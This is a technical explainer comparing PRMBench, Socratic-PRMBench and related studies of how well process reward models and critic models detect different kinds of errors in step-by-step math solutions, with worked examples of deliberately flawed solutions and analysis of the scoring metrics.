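PRMBench assigns every error a category, which ProcessBench does not, but its errors are injected. Song and colleagues released it in January 2025 and tested 25 models on it. The strongest models caught most misapplied rules but overlooked most missing conditions. How often they caught arithmetic slips is unknown because no category isolates them.

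### How GPT-4o altered the solutions

Song and colleagues started from PRM800K solutions in which every step was correct. They gave GPT-4o one solution at a time, with a definition of one kind of error, and asked for a plausible but flawed version. GPT-4o could change steps, add steps or rewrite the problem. It also had to list the steps that were now wrong, so the same model produced both the errors and the labels.

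In one of the published examples, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and 1.50 dollars in the United States. The task is to find how many dollars 1,000,000 lire are worth at the exchange rate implied by those prices.

| Step | Original solution | Altered solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 1,000,000 × 1.50 / 1200 | Same |
| 2 | There are two ways to work this out | Same |
| 3 | The second is easier: 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125 | Same |
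| 4 | Now x = 1,000,000 × 0.00125 | Same |
| 5 | So x = 1250 | Same |
| 6 | That's the final answer | But transaction fees add 10% |
| 7 | Right, so it's 1250 dollars | So x = 1250 + 0.10 × 1250 |
| 8 | | That gives x = 1375 |
| 9 | | Right, so it's 1375 dollars |

The problem mentions no fee, so step 6 is an invention. The arithmetic after it is correct.

PRMBench has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels, with 750 to 758 solutions for each kind of error. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the solutions, judging whether each altered version was plausible, wrong in the intended way and different from the original. Over 92% passed the first two checks and over 98% passed the third, which is about the same quality as EIC-Math. The volunteers were not asked whether GPT-4o's list of wrong steps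 was complete.

### Eight kinds of error and one test without any

PRMBench names its categories after abilities, so solutions with missing conditions come under "prerequisite sensitivity". The names below describe the errors themselves, and the examples come from the paper.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A true step that the solution doesn't need | Dividing 1.50 by 1200 again to confirm 0.00125 |
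| Circular logic | Reasoning that returns to its own starting point | Assuming that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2 and using this to "verify" it |
| Counterfactual | A claim that contradicts the facts or an established theory | The 10% fee |
| Step contradiction | A conflict between two steps | Deriving x² = x + 1, then substituting x² = x − 1 |
| Domain inconsistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | Replacing x³ with the cube root of x |
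| Confident hallucination | A false claim in an overly certain tone | "Actually, after a closer look", 0.00125 × 1,000,000 is 12,500 |
| Missing prerequisite | A necessary condition is absent | Accepting x = −2 as a solution of (√(x − 3))² = 5 |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement that looks right | Applying the mean value theorem to a function with three components |

By the mean value theorem, a smooth function's average slope over an interval equals its slope at some point inside. Each component of a three-component function has such a point, but the points may differ, so the theorem doesn't extend to the function as a whole.

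These categories overlap by definition. Domain inconsistencies and confident hallucinations are both special cases of counterfactuals, and circular logic is a special case of redundancy. The example of a confident hallucination is an arithmetic slip that contradicts an earlier step, which gives 1250, so it would fit the step contradiction category just as well. Arithmetic slips could appear in several other categories too, and the labels don't distinguish them from other errors.

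The domain inconsistency example treats x³ as equal to the cube root of x, which is true only when x is −1, 0 or 1, so it's hard to see what other domain the rule could come from. The solution then incorrectly simplifies −2x to −x, a second error that GPT-4o's explanation doesn't mention. A verifier could flag that last step for its algebra and still get credit for detecting a domain inconsistency.

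In a comparison of arithmetic and other errors, PRMBench is therefore useful only for the other errors. Its domain inconsistencies are the category closest to conceptual errors, its missing prerequisites match the missing conditions in the notebook problem, and its step contradictions and circular logic cover part of what other lists call logical errors.

A ninth test consists of 165 error-free solutions that take different routes to the answer, all written by QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model. Only false alarms can lower a verifier's score on this test, so a verifier that accepts every step gets 100. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, prompted as a critic model, scored 100 but caught only 15.9% of the wrong steps across the whole benchmark.

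### PRMScore is the average of two F1 scores

Song and colleagues rank models by *PRMScore*:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps)

The first F1 uses wrong steps as the positive class, as in the first section, and the second uses correct steps. The paper says only that the weights were chosen to separate the models as well as possible, but the published scores fit weights of one half each. GPT-4o's F1 scores of 46.7 and 86.9 average to 66.8, which matches its published score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's scores of 45.1 and 91.4 average to 68.25, published as 68.2.

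A verifier can get a middling PRMScore without detecting any errors. About 16% of the steps are wrong, so a verifier that never flags a step has an F1 of 0 on wrong steps and about 91.5 on correct ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. Flipping a coin for each step gives about 43. The paper lists random guessing at 50, which is too high for this share of wrong steps, and notes that some models score below it. Math-Shepherd, the lowest-scoring PRM at 47.0, scores slightly higher than both strategies.

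Models with similar PRMScores can also behave very differently. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.8, but the Qwen PRM caught 38.7% of wrong steps and flagged 6.2% of correct ones, while DeepSeek-R1 caught 60.5% and flagged 16.9%.

### Missing prerequisites are the hardest mistakes to catch

The paper's appendix gives the rates behind the scores. Each cell below shows the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate, as rounded percentages. The Qwen model is a PRM, and the other three are critic models.

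| Category | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain inconsistency | 59 / 10 | 80 / 19 | 77 / 17 | 84 / 14 |
| Step contradiction | 55 / 8 | 74 / 16 | 69 / 12 | 66 / 14 |
| Confident hallucination | 64 / 6 | 57 / 10 | 56 / 9 | 78 / 11 |
| Counterfactual | 51 / 7 | 55 / 11 | 56 / 10 | 69 / 22 |
| Deception | 44 / 6 | 39 / 10 | 37 / 8 | 54 / 13 |
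| Missing prerequisite | 24 / 6 | 35 / 11 | 28 / 10 | 44 / 17 |
| Circular logic | 23 / 6 | 66 / 35 | 44 / 17 | 57 / 28 |
| Redundancy | 5 / 3 | 70 / 34 | 47 / 9 | 53 / 18 |

Apart from redundancy and circular logic, which need not make a solution wrong, all four models detected missing prerequisites least often. Differences in false alarm rates explain little of this. GPT-4o flagged correct steps 8 percentage points more often in solutions with domain inconsistencies than in those with missing prerequisites, but it detected domain inconsistencies 46 points more often.

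A likely reason is that the false claim about x³ appears in the text, while a missing prerequisite leaves no false statement to find. In the paper's example, the solution treats (√(x − 3))² = 5 as |x − 3| = 5 and solves that equation correctly to get 8 and −2. To reject −2, the verifier has to apply a condition the solution never mentions, that x − 3 can't be negative under a square root.

On EIC-Math, by contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly all solutions with a missing step. But the model only had to judge the solution as a whole, and the final answer was always wrong, so it could succeed by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

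Follow-on steps don't account for the pattern either. PRMBench also reports how often a verifier flagged the first wrong step of a solution. For missing prerequisites, the four models did so in 25%, 33%, 27% and 35% of solutions, in the order of the table. For domain inconsistencies, the figures are 66%, 81%, 79% and 77%. (Earlier false alarms apparently don't count against a verifier here, so this is more lenient than the first-error accuracy of ProcessBench.)

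The gap may be partly specific to these math solutions, though. Song and colleagues built a companion set in the same way for biology, chemistry and physics. In math, the 72B Qwen PRM's PRMScore is 11 points lower for missing prerequisites than for deceptions. In the three sciences, the difference is only 1 to 5 points. The scores aren't comparable between math and science because the science solutions are shorter and have a larger share of wrong steps, but the order of the categories evidently isn't fixed.

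An error's position in the solution could also matter. Confident hallucinations first appear at step 11 on average, missing prerequisites at step 6 and circular logic at step 5. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, caught later errors more often, whereas the proprietary critic models were about equally good at any position. If the Qwen PRM behaves like those PRMs, position could help explain why it did best on confident hallucinations, but it can't explain why GPT-4o had trouble with missing prerequisites.

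### Some misses are disagreements with the labels

The product-of-cosines example from the first section shows how much the detection rates depend on which steps GPT-4o listed as wrong. Step 9 is part of the detour labelled wrong, but it contains only the correct formula for a sum of sines. Gemini 2.0 Thinking gave it full marks for validity, which counts as a missed error. Gemini also passed step 14, a true remark that the detour doesn't help. Step 12 contains a false calculation, so Gemini's failure to flag it was a real error.

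The last step, "the mistake didn't change the value of x", is labelled "correct", but GPT-4o and Gemini both gave it the lowest possible score. A person might agree with either the label or the models.

GPT-4o's score of 99.2 on the ninth test gives a rough idea of how common such disputes are. If this is its F1 on correct steps, it flagged about 1.6% of them. In solutions with errors other than redundancy and circular logic, it flagged 10% to 19% of the correct steps. The rate may be higher there because correct steps near an injected error look suspicious, or depend on the error without appearing in GPT-4o's list. QwQ's solutions may also be cleaner than those in PRM800K.

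### Redundant steps: 70% caught or 5%, with equal precision

Solutions in the redundancy category average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 are redundant. The next table uses ten average solutions, which contain 20 redundant steps and 133 others.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps flagged | 14 of 20 (70.4%) | 1 of 20 (5.4%) |
| Other steps flagged | 45 of 133 (33.5%) | 3 or 4 of 133 (2.6%) |
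| Precision | 24% | 24% |

GPT-4o found 13 times as many redundant steps, but three-quarters of the steps each model flagged weren't labelled redundant. Flagging steps at random would give a precision of 13%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking did considerably better than both, with a precision of about 44% and a detection rate of 47%.

PRMs and critic models can't be compared fairly here because they had different instructions. The prompt for the critic models asks for two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy, while most PRMs produce a single score for correctness. The paper doesn't specify which of the critic models' scores counts in which category, but judging by the results of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the redundancy score must decide the results for redundancy and circular logic. The model flagged most of the correct steps in the redundancy category, as described earlier, and 74% in the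 circular logic category, but under 2% in each of the other six.

GPT-4o's many false alarms may come partly from the benchmark's own examples. PRM800K solutions are conversational, and even the original gelato solution contains filler, such as "That's the final answer" and the closing sentence that repeats it. In the redundant version of that solution, the closing sentence is still labelled as a good step. But the prompt for the critic models includes a worked example in which the same closing sentence gets the highest score for redundancy. A critic model that follows this example will flag sentences labelled as good. GPT-4o's overall PRMScore was slightly higher without any worked examples (68.1) than with the standard two (66.8), though that is weak evidence for this explanation.

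The PRM catches few redundant steps because they are true and it was trained to recognise correct steps. Counting PRM800K's neutral steps as positive, as Lightman and colleagues did, reinforces this. Automatic labels have much the same effect, because repeating a division doesn't reduce the chance of reaching the right answer.

Two PRMs from the RLHFlow project flagged redundant steps less often than other steps. One flagged 1.2% of redundant steps and 3.9% of other steps, and the other flagged 2.4% and 7.7%. This may be because a step that repeats an earlier result is among the least likely to be wrong. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral steps to make them more sensitive to redundancy.

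Scoring redundancy separately seems to help PRMs too. ReasonEval-7B, which scores validity and redundancy separately, caught 25.1% of redundant steps with a false-alarm rate of 6.0%. Its PRMScore of 61.0 in this category is the best of any PRM in the original study. It had little success with circular logic, flagging 13.6% of the wrong steps and 10.2% of the correct ones.

Whether a PRM should flag redundant steps depends on what it is used for. A PRM used to find mistakes can reasonably accept a step that is correct but unnecessary. PRMScore counts this as an error, which lowers the overall scores of PRMs that behave as they were trained to.

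### People find missing prerequisites about as easily as other errors

Song and colleagues also had three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent label 450 of the solutions, 50 from each of the nine categories. The volunteers' overall PRMScore was 83.8, compared with 68.8 for the best models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Thinking. In the eight categories with errors, they scored between 80.2 (redundancy) and 86.1 (confident hallucinations).

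The human volunteers scored 81.6 on missing prerequisites, where no model in the study got above 63.3. So people can spot these errors, and most of GPT-4o's labels for them must be close to what a careful reader would choose. Small differences between the human scores don't mean much, because each volunteer did three whole categories alone, and a low score could be due to a hard category or a tired volunteer. The volunteers scored 96.2 on the test without errors, which is lower than most models and would mean that they flagged around 7% of correct steps.

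### A weak link with picking the right answer

People often use PRMs to choose between several solutions to a problem. To test how well this works, Song and colleagues had QwQ-Preview-32B write eight solutions to each problem in four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. They then scored the steps with each PRM and selected the solution with the highest product of step scores.

PRMScore was a poor guide to how well a PRM picks right answers. Across 13 PRMs, the Somers' D between PRMScore and the share of right answers averaged 0.28, meaning that when two PRMs differ, the one with the higher PRMScore picks right answers more often about 64% of the time. For a group of seven PRMs on MATH and OlympiadBench, D was −0.05. Math-Shepherd has the lowest PRMScore of the 13, but it picked a right answer for 83.8% of problems, compared with 83.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose PRMScore is 18.5 points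 higher.

Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs are bad at recognising when a right answer rests on faulty reasoning. That may be true, and Gan and colleagues saw a similar split between finding errors and choosing solutions. But the PRMs all scored between 82.6% and 84.4% at choosing solutions, so there was little variation for PRMScore to predict. The researchers tested the critic models on only 200 problems per benchmark. With a sample of that size, chance alone gives a typical error of nearly 3 percentage points on MATH, which is larger than the 1.8-point standard deviation of the models' scores there.

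### Small samples and leftover scores

DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini were expensive to run, so Song and colleagues tested them on just 394 solutions, fewer than 50 per category. DeepSeek-R1 detected the first wrong step in 35% of solutions with missing prerequisites (95% interval roughly 23–49%) and 77% of those with domain inconsistencies (roughly 63–87%). That gap is therefore real, but most of the smaller differences between DeepSeek-R1's rates for other categories could be chance.

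PRMBench's main and detailed results for Skywork-PRM-7B disagree in four of the eight categories. The PRMScore for counterfactuals is 69.4 in the main results but 36.7 in the detailed ones, which have similarly low scores for circular logic, missing prerequisites and deceptions. An old run with a different threshold would explain the low scores, because the PRM flagged about 70% or more of the correct steps as wrong in those four categories.

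Skywork-PRM-7B caught 76% of missing prerequisites and only 55% of domain inconsistencies, the reverse of the usual pattern. But it also wrongly flagged 71% of correct steps in the missing-prerequisite category, compared with 13% in the domain-inconsistency category, so its higher detection rate for missing prerequisites mostly reflects a tendency to flag steps whether or not they contain an error.

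In September 2025, the PRMBench leaderboard still listed the PRM's overall score as 36.2. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for medical reasoning, reran the test and got 65.1, the same as the main results, so the low scores are evidently out of date.

Results for PRMs trained on PRM800K may also be distorted. PRMBench takes its original solutions from both the training and test portions of that dataset, so these PRMs may have seen some of them with every step marked as acceptable. This could make them more likely to accept an altered version, but that can't be checked from the published results.

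### Scores from 2026

Newer PRMs have improved on these results, though their scores by category are PRMScores, not detection rates. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRM that reads the whole solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps before judging a step. It writes an analysis that checks the step against the problem and the steps before and after it, then gives a verdict. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) instead retrains Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 12,000 paired examples, in several rounds. The table shows the result after the third round.

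| Category | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Same, retrained | GPRM-14B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 49.1 | 52.5 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | 55.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 57.7 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Deception | 69.1 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Domain inconsistency | 66.3 | 67.5 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| Step contradiction | 67.4 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Counterfactual | 71.7 | 73.2 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
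| Confident hallucination | 78.5 | 75.0 | 82.6 | 86.1 |

GPRM-14B trails the human volunteers by 4 to 9 points in the last five rows, but by 16 points on missing prerequisites and 17 on circular logic. Retraining the Qwen PRM helped most in those same two categories but made it slightly worse at catching confident hallucinations, which had been its strongest category. The PRM trained for *MedPRMBench* shows a similar pattern, with its lowest PRMBench scores on redundancy (52.8), circular logic (55.6) and missing prerequisites (56.9).

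Part of GPRM's advantage may come from training on data similar to PRMBench's. Zhang and colleagues trained it on solutions with injected errors of named types and on difficult examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. ROSCOE's embeddings were also fine-tuned on injected errors. The GPRM results table has some mistakes, such as giving Gemini 2.0 Thinking an overall score of 70.3 instead of 68.8, so the comparisons with older models need checking against the original paper.

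There seem to be no PRMBench results for the strongest general models of the past year. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey that collects verifier scores from the benchmark papers, lists results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Thinking but none for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The detection rates by category are therefore for models from early 2025 or before, and current critic models could be much better at noticing a missing condition.

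## Socratic-PRMBench: errors sorted by the kind of reasoning step

Unlike PRMBench, which sorts errors by what is wrong with a step, *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them first by what the step was meant to do, such as planning the solution or drawing a conclusion, and then by what went wrong. This group is different from the Li and colleagues who built EIC-Math. Verifiers mostly did worst on errors in the opening steps, where a solver restates the problem and makes a plan, and better on errors near the end. Part of that difference probably comes from the labels and the scoring.

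### Six patterns and 20 sub-types

A step's *reasoning pattern* is the function it serves. The benchmark has six patterns, and all but Regather had already appeared in a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues, who had GPT-4 work on the P versus NP problem.

| Pattern | What the step does | Sub-types of error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Restates the problem | *Inconsistency*: the new version doesn't match the original. *Counterfactuality*: it includes a false fact |
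| Decomposition | Splits the problem into parts or makes a plan | *Unsoundness*: a part is wrong. *Incompleteness*: a part or condition is missing. *Redundancy*: a part is unnecessary |
| Regather | Collects relevant facts, definitions and principles | *Imprecision*: wrong information or an unsuitable definition. *Incompleteness*: a key principle is missing. *Redundancy*: irrelevant material |
| Deduction | Draws a conclusion from premises | *Premise* unsoundness, incompleteness or redundancy. *Conclusion* invalidity (it doesn't follow), inconsistency (it contradicts an earlier one) or counterfactuality (it contradicts known facts) |
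| Verification | Checks earlier steps and repairs them | *Detection error*: the check misses a mistake. *Correction error*: it replaces the mistake with another |
| Integration | Combines earlier conclusions into a final one | *Inconsistency*, *incompleteness* or *redundancy* in the conclusions it uses. *Unsoundness*: they are fine, but the result is wrong |

"Verification" here means a solver checking its own work, not a verifier's verdict. Arithmetic slips have no sub-type of their own. The notebook step "25% of 48 is 14 dollars" would count as an invalid conclusion, as would a faulty inference with no numbers.

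The paper's opening example is a differential equation whose solution leaves the constant C undetermined. The same error can occur in a simpler problem, where a curve has slope 2x and passes through the point (1, 4), and the task is to find its height at x = 2.

| Step | Pattern | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformation | We need the curve with slope 2x through (1, 4), and its height at x = 2 |
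| 2 | Decomposition | First integrate 2x, then put x = 2 into the result |
| 3 | Deduction | Integrating gives y = x² + C |
| 4 | Deduction | At x = 2, y = 4 + C |
| 5 | Deduction | So the height is 4 |

The plan in step 2 leaves out the point (1, 4), which would give C = 3 and a height of 7. In the paper's version, the PRM flagged step 5 but passed step 2, where the error began.

### How GPT-4o added the errors

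Li and colleagues needed correct solutions with a pattern for every step. They had GPT-4o rewrite 19,000 existing solutions in this form and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the results. The fine-tuned model then wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and MathBench, which has high-school and university questions. The researchers kept a solution only if its final answer was right and GPT-4o found no wrong step.

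Next, GPT-4o received a correct solution and one of the 20 error sub-types, with instructions to introduce that error and reach a wrong answer. As in PRMBench, it also listed the steps that were now wrong. The paper says each sub-type started with 150 solutions, but its numbers for the four sources add up to 160, which fits the final counts better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether each altered solution was plausible and contained the intended kind of error, and 92.7% passed. Three volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree checked 10% of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. Neither Gemini nor the volunteers had to check GPT-4o's list of wrong steps. The filter may also favour Gemini, which was later one of the critic models tested, because it removed errors that Gemini couldn't recognise.

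The final benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions, averaging 8.7 steps, of which 3.0 are wrong. Deduction has the most solutions (926) and verification the fewest (215).

### Scores by pattern

The scores are PRMScores, a metric also used by PRMBench that averages two F1 scores. The paper shows results by pattern only in a chart, so the figures below are plain averages of the published sub-type scores. The first two models are PRMs and the other two are critic models.

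| Pattern | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 60.1 | 52.7 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Decomposition | 57.2 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| Regather | 59.2 | 58.3 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Deduction | 71.0 | 65.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Verification | 65.8 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 |
| Integration | 79.2 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Overall (published) | 68.0 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |

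Three of these models do worst on the transformation pattern, and the Qwen PRM does worst on decomposition. Two of the four do best on integration and the other two on verification.

Li and colleagues suggest that PRM training data contains many deductions and few examples of patterns such as decomposition, but they don't count the patterns in any training set. Their explanation also doesn't cover critic models, which score lower on the same three patterns even though they weren't trained as PRMs. Solvers' checks of their own work are presumably rare in the training data too, yet Math-Shepherd did best on those.

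The labels may also explain this, because an error in a transformation comes early and affects more of the solution. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary verifier that flags only the first wrong step of each solution, calculated from the average numbers of steps.

| Pattern | First error at step | Wrong steps | All steps | Imaginary verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 1.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 55.7 |
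| Decomposition | 3.0 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 64.5 |
| Regather | 3.1 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 68.5 |
| Deduction | 5.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 67.3 |
| Verification | 6.9 | 3.8 | 10.8 | 62.5 |
| Integration | 7.2 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 79.8 |

This verifier finds the source of every error, but it scores 24 points higher on integration than on transformation because it passes the follow-on steps. Real verifiers may also pass these steps. The critic models' prompt includes the instruction to "evaluate each step independently", and a step that correctly uses a wrong number can look fine in isolation.

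Regather and deduction make a fairer comparison, since their solutions have almost the same length and number of wrong steps. The Qwen PRM and o3-mini both score about 12 points lower on regather than on deduction. Without the redundancy sub-types, the gap is 11 points for the Qwen PRM, 5 for o3-mini and less than 1 for GPT-4o. So the PRM seems to have more trouble with errors in gathering information, which fits the training-data explanation. However, the errors also come about two steps earlier in the regather solutions.

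### Some verifiers approve too much, others reject too much

Li and colleagues also report accuracy on correct and wrong steps separately.

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 62.8% |
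| o3-mini | 82.6% | 69.0% |

Most of these verifiers lean towards accepting steps, as on PRMBench, but Skywork-PRM-7B marked more than three-quarters of the correct steps as wrong. The researchers ran the PRMs with PRMBench's toolkit, so a badly placed threshold may explain this result, as with the same PRM's outdated PRMBench scores.

A verifier's strong bias toward marking steps correct or incorrect distorts comparisons between categories. Skywork-PRM-7B's detection rates can differ only slightly from one category to another, while a category can look hard for the Qwen PRM just because its errors fall slightly short of the threshold for being flagged.

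PRMScore adds a distortion of its own because the share of wrong steps varies between patterns. If the Qwen PRM had the two rates in the table for every pattern, it would score about 65 on transformation and 68 on integration. With Skywork-PRM-7B's rates, the order would be reversed, with about 52 on transformation and 39 on integration. (Its actual scores were 38.6 and 41.2, so its rates must vary between patterns, but the paper doesn't give them separately.)

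### Flags that come too late

The other measurement compares the positions of the labelled errors with those of the steps the models flagged. Flags from the Qwen PRM and o3-mini were concentrated later in the solutions than the errors. Math-Shepherd's were concentrated earlier, which Li and colleagues attribute to false alarms on early steps.

Socratic-PRMBench interprets the later flags as a delay in detecting errors. But the chart pools all the reasoning patterns, and a verifier could produce the same shift without delay. If it missed most transformation errors, which start around step 1 or 2, and caught most integration errors, which start around step 7, its flags would come later on average even if each one fell on exactly the right step.

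There are good reasons to expect some real delay, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe a verifier that reads forwards and asks only whether each step is supported by the problem and the steps before it. Let Iᵢ = 1 if step i passes this test, and let Oᵢ = 1 if step i is a valid basis for the next step. The forward verifier stops at

τ_seq = min {i : Iᵢ = 0}

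A verifier that also looks one step ahead can stop at

τ_exp = min {i : Iᵢ = 0, or Iᵢ = 1 and Oᵢ = 0}

The second position can never be later than the first, since it is the minimum of a larger set. A forward verifier can let through a step like the plan in the curve problem. Integrating and then substituting is sensible, and the gap becomes obvious only when the answer has to be a number but still contains C. Even τ_exp may come after the true source of the error, so Wang and colleagues add a stage that tries repairing earlier steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency.

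On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, this method located between 0 and 6 percentage points more of the first errors than a forward-only method, depending on the model, and the largest gain came with more false alarms. On an addition task with adjustable depth, the forward-only method was slightly better at the shallowest setting (99.4 compared with 98.4) and clearly worse at the deepest (46.6 compared with 56.5). This suggests that delay matters more when many steps follow an error.

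The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the actions of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases. The paper suggests that an early mistake causes later ones, which are easier to recognise than the original.

But verifiers also pick the wrong step when an error doesn't affect later steps. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) replaced one middle step of a correct PRM800K solution and left the later steps unchanged. Three critic models reported an error in 88% to 94% of these solutions, but identified the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions, so some of the incorrect locations were probably false alarms, which can fall before the real error as easily as after it.

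It is unclear what a category's score measures, because Socratic-PRMBench counts every wrong step in a solution towards the category of the injected error. If steps 2 and 5 of the curve solution are labelled wrong, a verifier that flags only step 5 gets a 50% detection rate for decomposition errors, although it missed the faulty decomposition in step 2 and caught only a deduction. Solutions with an injected transformation error have 4.2 wrong steps on average, and most of these are probably follow-on steps that do other kinds of reasoning. A detection rate for the first wrong step alone would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

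### The same step, labelled both ways

| | By function | By nature of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2, the plan without the point (1, 4) | Decomposition | Missing condition |
| Step 5, "So the height is 4" | Deduction | Logical error (it assumes that C is 0) |

Step 2's label by function shows which part of the solver's work failed. Its label by nature is a better guide to catching the error, here by comparing the plan with the conditions in the problem. A deduction that ignored (1, 4) would need much the same check, but a plan with a superfluous part would need a different one, even though its function is the same as step 2's.

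Socratic-PRMBench's results can be sorted by kind of error as well as by reasoning pattern. Four patterns (decomposition, regather, deduction and integration) each have one sub-type for redundant material, one for missing material and one for wrong material, counting "imprecision" as wrong. The table averages each kind of error over the four patterns. Its last two rows show the gap between the highest and lowest averages, first with these 12 sub-types grouped by kind of error and then with them grouped by pattern.

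| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant material | 63.0 | 59.5 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| Missing material | 66.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 73.6 |
| Wrong material | 67.5 | 63.8 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Spread by kind of error | 4.6 | 4.3 | 16.3 | 13.3 |
| Spread by pattern | 19.9 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 14.0 |

For the two PRMs, the reasoning pattern of a step affects detection more than the kind of error does. For GPT-4o, the kind of error matters more, and for o3-mini the two matter about equally. Ranking errors by pattern would therefore hide most of the difference between the errors that are easy for GPT-4o to catch and those that are hard.

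Redundancy is the hardest error for all four. Li and colleagues say it is consistently harder than other errors in the same reasoning pattern because redundant steps look normal. In integration, redundancy does have the lowest score for 10 of the 11 models, but in decomposition it is lowest for only 5. The critic models had to score redundant steps for "validity", without the separate redundancy score used in PRMBench, so a model that followed the prompt could reasonably pass a true but unnecessary step.

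Verifiers score only 1 to 4 points lower on missing material than on wrong material, a much smaller gap than PRMBench's results would suggest. This is possibly because GPT-4o had to make every altered solution end in a wrong answer. An omission then leads to false statements later in the solution, and a verifier gets credit for flagging those.

Either way of sorting would be harder to apply to natural errors, because ordinary solutions don't come with a pattern for each step, and one step may plan, gather facts and deduce all at once. Sorting errors by their nature is also difficult. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators labelled model-written solutions to hard physics questions. Two categories accounted for 74.5% of their error labels, and the researchers dropped error types from the main study. Pairs of annotators chose the same first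 wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% if choices one step apart count as agreement. If they had labelled by the step's function, a disagreement of one step could have changed the category as well.

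## Errors in real model solutions, sorted by type

Natural errors are hard to sort, as the disagreements among Yeadon and colleagues' annotators showed, but four other groups have tried. Their results suggest roughly how common each type is, which injected errors can't show because researchers decide how many of each type to insert. None of the four groups reports how often verifiers caught each type of natural error.

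### Four ways of assigning a type

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) looks for errors in synthetic math data, which language models write for training other models. The benchmark contains 2,000 questions with injected errors and 610 wrong answers with natural ones. To inject the errors, the researchers prompted three models to write questions with a particular fault, such as missing information or contradictory conditions. Three models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters produced the wrong answers while trying to solve valid questions, in prose or in code.

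Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, study solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. (They call these "false positives", which are unrelated to a verifier's false alarms, and they are a different group from the Wang and colleagues of the previous section.)

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) ask whether reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers also improves the reasoning steps. They trained a very small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in its solutions.

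*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) includes the most recent models, because it has since been updated with models from 2026. It covers engineering problems, so its mix of errors may not carry over to mathematics.

| Material | What gets a label | Who labelled it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 wrong answers to synthetic math questions | The whole answer, by its earliest error | Graduate students, with expert review | κ of 0.70 to 0.91, depending on type and difficulty |
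| Right answers with flawed reasoning | The whole solution | Human annotators | Not reported |
| GSM8K solutions by a small model | The whole solution, with several tags allowed | GPT-4o | 57.8% accuracy against human labels |
| 137 wrong answers to engineering problems | The whole answer, by its most fundamental error | Three experts per answer | κ of 0.91 |

Here κ is Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

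κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

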